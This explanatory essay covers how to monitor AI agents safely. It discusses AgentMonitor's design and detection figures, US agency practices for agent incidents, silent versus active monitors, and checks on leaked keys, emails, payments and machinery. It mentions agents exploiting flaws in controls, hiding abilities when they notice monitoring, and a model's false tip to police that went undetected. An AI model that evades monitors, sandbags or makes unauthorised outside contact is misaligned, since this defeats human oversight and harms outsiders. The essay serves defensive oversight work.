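Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, tried to make live tests of agents safe by adding a monitor that could stop a test. They argued that sandboxes leave out much of what happens on the real web. Their AgentMonitor, which used GPT-3.5, examined each action just before the agent used the web or the file system. It gave the action a safety score from 0 to 100 and stopped the test if the score was below the researchers' threshold of 68. A fixed rule gave zero to any action that used a file or web address outside an approved list. Suspicious actions went into a log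 for people to examine.

To test the monitor, the researchers took 1,965 outputs from AutoGPT, an early agent, and treated them all as safe after examining 100. They wrote 57 unsafe or off-task outputs and replaced 30% of the originals with these. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its flags were correct.

Those figures imply it wrongly flagged about 9% of the good outputs. If only 1% of actions were bad, roughly one flag in ten would be correct. The test was also easier than real use. Replacing 30% of the outputs meant using each of the 57 examples about ten times on average, so the researchers probably used many of the same examples to both tune and test the monitor.

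Naihin and colleagues considered agents running directly on a user's computer, possibly with full control of it and no container. They worried mainly about irreversible harm, so their monitor acts before each step. Current models would interpret the actions far better than GPT-3.5 did. But the monitor stops an agent based on a prediction, without querying anything to check whether the prediction is right.

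### Checking the monitor

A tool-using monitor is itself an AI agent, so advice about agents applies to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Letting a monitor query a payment account at will would go against that advice. Limiting it to a short menu of choices would come much closer to following the advice, because the fixed program would hold the access to sensitive information.

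US agencies have also published advice for companies that train and test the most capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency released on 16 October 2026. They include minimal access, single-use infrastructure and a strict allowlist that sends all traffic through a monitored gateway. Companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

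Several of the practices concern monitors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have both people and AI systems try to defeat their monitors, and should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use in place of "AI".) After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before any agent restarts.

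The practices also include placing canaries, which are decoys such as fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An agent that uses one has gone somewhere it shouldn't. An operator could plant a canary to test whether a monitor stays within its limits. Canaries also make live checks riskier, because a monitor that tried every key it found would set off other people's alarms.

Using another language model to supervise the monitor raises the question of who supervises that model. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) partly answers this by noting that checking a specific safety condition can be much easier than doing the agent's task. A network rule can block internet access regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, a fixed program can confirm that the monitor sent only permitted requests, even if nobody can confirm that the monitor's verdicts are right. People still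 have to check the program, but it is short and rarely changes.

The records matter as much as the rules. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the October practices neglect the identities and access tokens through which agents act. The practices do refer to a separate government report on protecting tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. He recommends using logs from the system that received a request, because the agent doesn't write them. For the shop, that means comparing the monitor's log with the payment company's. Mitiga may benefit from this advice, but the reasoning still holds.

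This guidance rests mostly on established security practice, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works for AI agents. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in a NIST report that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems were still at an early stage. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted more work on revoking agents' credentials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further guidance on agents and on what to log.

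### Monitors that never interact with the agent

Lu thinks a monitor used in tests of AI agents before release should only watch, because a capable agent may behave differently or hide its abilities if it notices the monitoring. The monitor collects the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent can read them. The findings go to people and can trigger a shutdown if the agent might affect real systems or exceeds limits agreed in advance.

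Live checks can reveal to the agent that it is being monitored. When the monitor asks the payment company about the leaked key, the company may update a record that the agent can see, such as the time someone last viewed the account. A monitor that approves or denies actions can't stay hidden, because each refusal shows the agent that something examined its request.

This objection is strongest when the goal is to learn how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. It is weaker for the shop, which mainly needs to know whether a thief can still use the key. Silence also has drawbacks, as Lu acknowledges. The findings don't correct the agent's behaviour, and the agent may notice the monitor anyway, so the other controls still have to work if it does.

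Lu accepts some active tests. The same design includes a verifier, independent of the monitor, that can run additional tests to find out whether a safety control worked. After a shutdown, for example, the verifier looks for programs that are still running and confirms that the agent's access permissions have been revoked. The shop needs similar information about its key.

The shop could keep its monitor silent and have a separate verifier run the live check after the agent has finished, when the agent can no longer react. The delay is acceptable for a check on finished work, but the shop has to check before the agent does anything irreversible and accept that the agent may notice.

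### Checking the leaked key

The shop should start with the payment company's list of keys. People identify the leaked key from the shop's own records, such as the alert that first reported it. The fixed program then looks up that key using a credential that can only read the list. If the company identifies keys by a number or their last few characters, the program doesn't need the secret key itself.

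| Result | What it shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as active | The key still works, or the list is out of date | Have a person revoke it now |
| Listed as revoked | Strong evidence that the agent's report is true | Look again later if the company's records can lag |
| Not in the list | The company may remove revoked keys, or the program may have looked in the wrong account | Check the account and the company's rules |
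| No reply, or access denied | Nothing about the key | Report "unable to determine" |

Some payment companies may not offer such a list, or may offer it only on a web page that a person has to open and read. If nobody can see the list, the shop can make one request with the leaked key itself.

Someone responsible for the payment account should approve that request in advance. The request should be for information that requires a valid key but includes no customer details. Requesting a public page would be safe but wouldn't test the key, since the page would load whether or not the key worked. The fixed program sends the request once, with no automatic retries, and records the time and the address it came from so that investigators don't later mistake it for the thief's. The program should keep only the result and discard any data in the reply.

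If the request succeeds, the key is active. If the company refuses it and gives revocation as the reason, the key is probably no longer active. Any other refusal is inconclusive; for example, an active key may lack permission for that request. The monitor should then report "unable to determine", and a person can revoke the key through the company's website. That person should first confirm that the shop's live software has already moved to a new key, or customers will be unable to pay.

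This procedure carries little risk because the shop owns the key, can choose a read-only request, and has an obvious remedy if the answer is bad. Many other live checks have none of these advantages.

### Messages to people

A monitor can check a message's address, facts and attachments before an agent sends it. It can also send a copy to a test address to find out whether the email system works, but it can't find out how the real recipient will react.

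Anthropic has disclosed that one of its models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that it went undetected for 72 days, TechRadar reports. According to National Law Review, the October practices count unauthorised contact with outsiders as an incident even when no computer has been attacked.

The email system could hold each message for ten minutes so that the monitor or a person can cancel it. This works less well for urgent messages, such as a fire warning, than for receipts. After a message is sent, the outgoing mail log can show what the agent sent and to whom. Asking the recipient would give better evidence of what they understood, but that requires sending another message, which may alarm them.

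### Payments without a test mode

If a bank offers no test mode, the monitor can test a payment route only with real money. A tiny payment to an account the shop owns shows that the route works, but a large payment to a supplier could still fail because the bank may apply different fraud checks or limits to it. Using a prepaid account that holds $50 and can't be overdrawn would cap the direct loss at about $50. It wouldn't limit indirect harm, such as a fraud alarm that freezes the shop's main account.

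When an agent claims to have made a payment, the bank statement is better evidence than another payment would be. A proposed payment to a new recipient is harder to check. The monitor can compare the account details with a contract or an earlier invoice, but an attacker may have changed those documents too. One of the best checks is still a phone call, normally made by a person, to a number the shop already had on file.

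### Physical equipment

Reversing a command to a machine may not reverse its effects. If an agent opens a valve by mistake, closing it again doesn't return the liquid to the tank. Even a network query can make old equipment fail, as the factory accidents with ping sweeps showed.

A monitor can sometimes avoid querying the machine by reading measurements that the plant already collects. If an agent claims to have closed a valve, a separate meter downstream should show that the flow has stopped. The plant can send a copy of these readings through a one-way link, so nothing the monitor does can reach the equipment. This is Lu's one-way channel, but used here to protect the machine from the monitor.

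The reading can still mislead. The flow may have stopped because someone switched off the pump, and if the valve is actually open, it would start again when the pump was turned back on. To find out, someone has to turn on the pump or inspect the valve. An engineer can do either during planned maintenance, with safety equipment in place. If the answer can't wait for maintenance, the operator has to act on an uncertain reading or risk a live test.
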